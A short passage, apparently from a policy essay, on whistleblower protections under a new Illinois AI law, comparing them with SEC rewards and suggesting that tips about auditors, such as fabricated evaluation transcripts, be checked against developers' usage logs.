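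The new Illinois law's whistleblower protections cover only developers' own risk staff, and large developers must give those employees an anonymous way to report violations internally. These employees might well know if an auditor never showed up. The auditor's own staff have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which remains in force. Neither state offers a reward. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, but a first fine in Illinois cannot exceed that amount.

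Rewards and anonymity also attract mistaken and malicious reports. An overseer can handle these by treating a tip as a reason to check, not as proof. If an employee says an evaluator invented half of its transcripts, the developer's usage logs should settle the matter within a day or two, and an honest evaluator would lose little from the inquiry.
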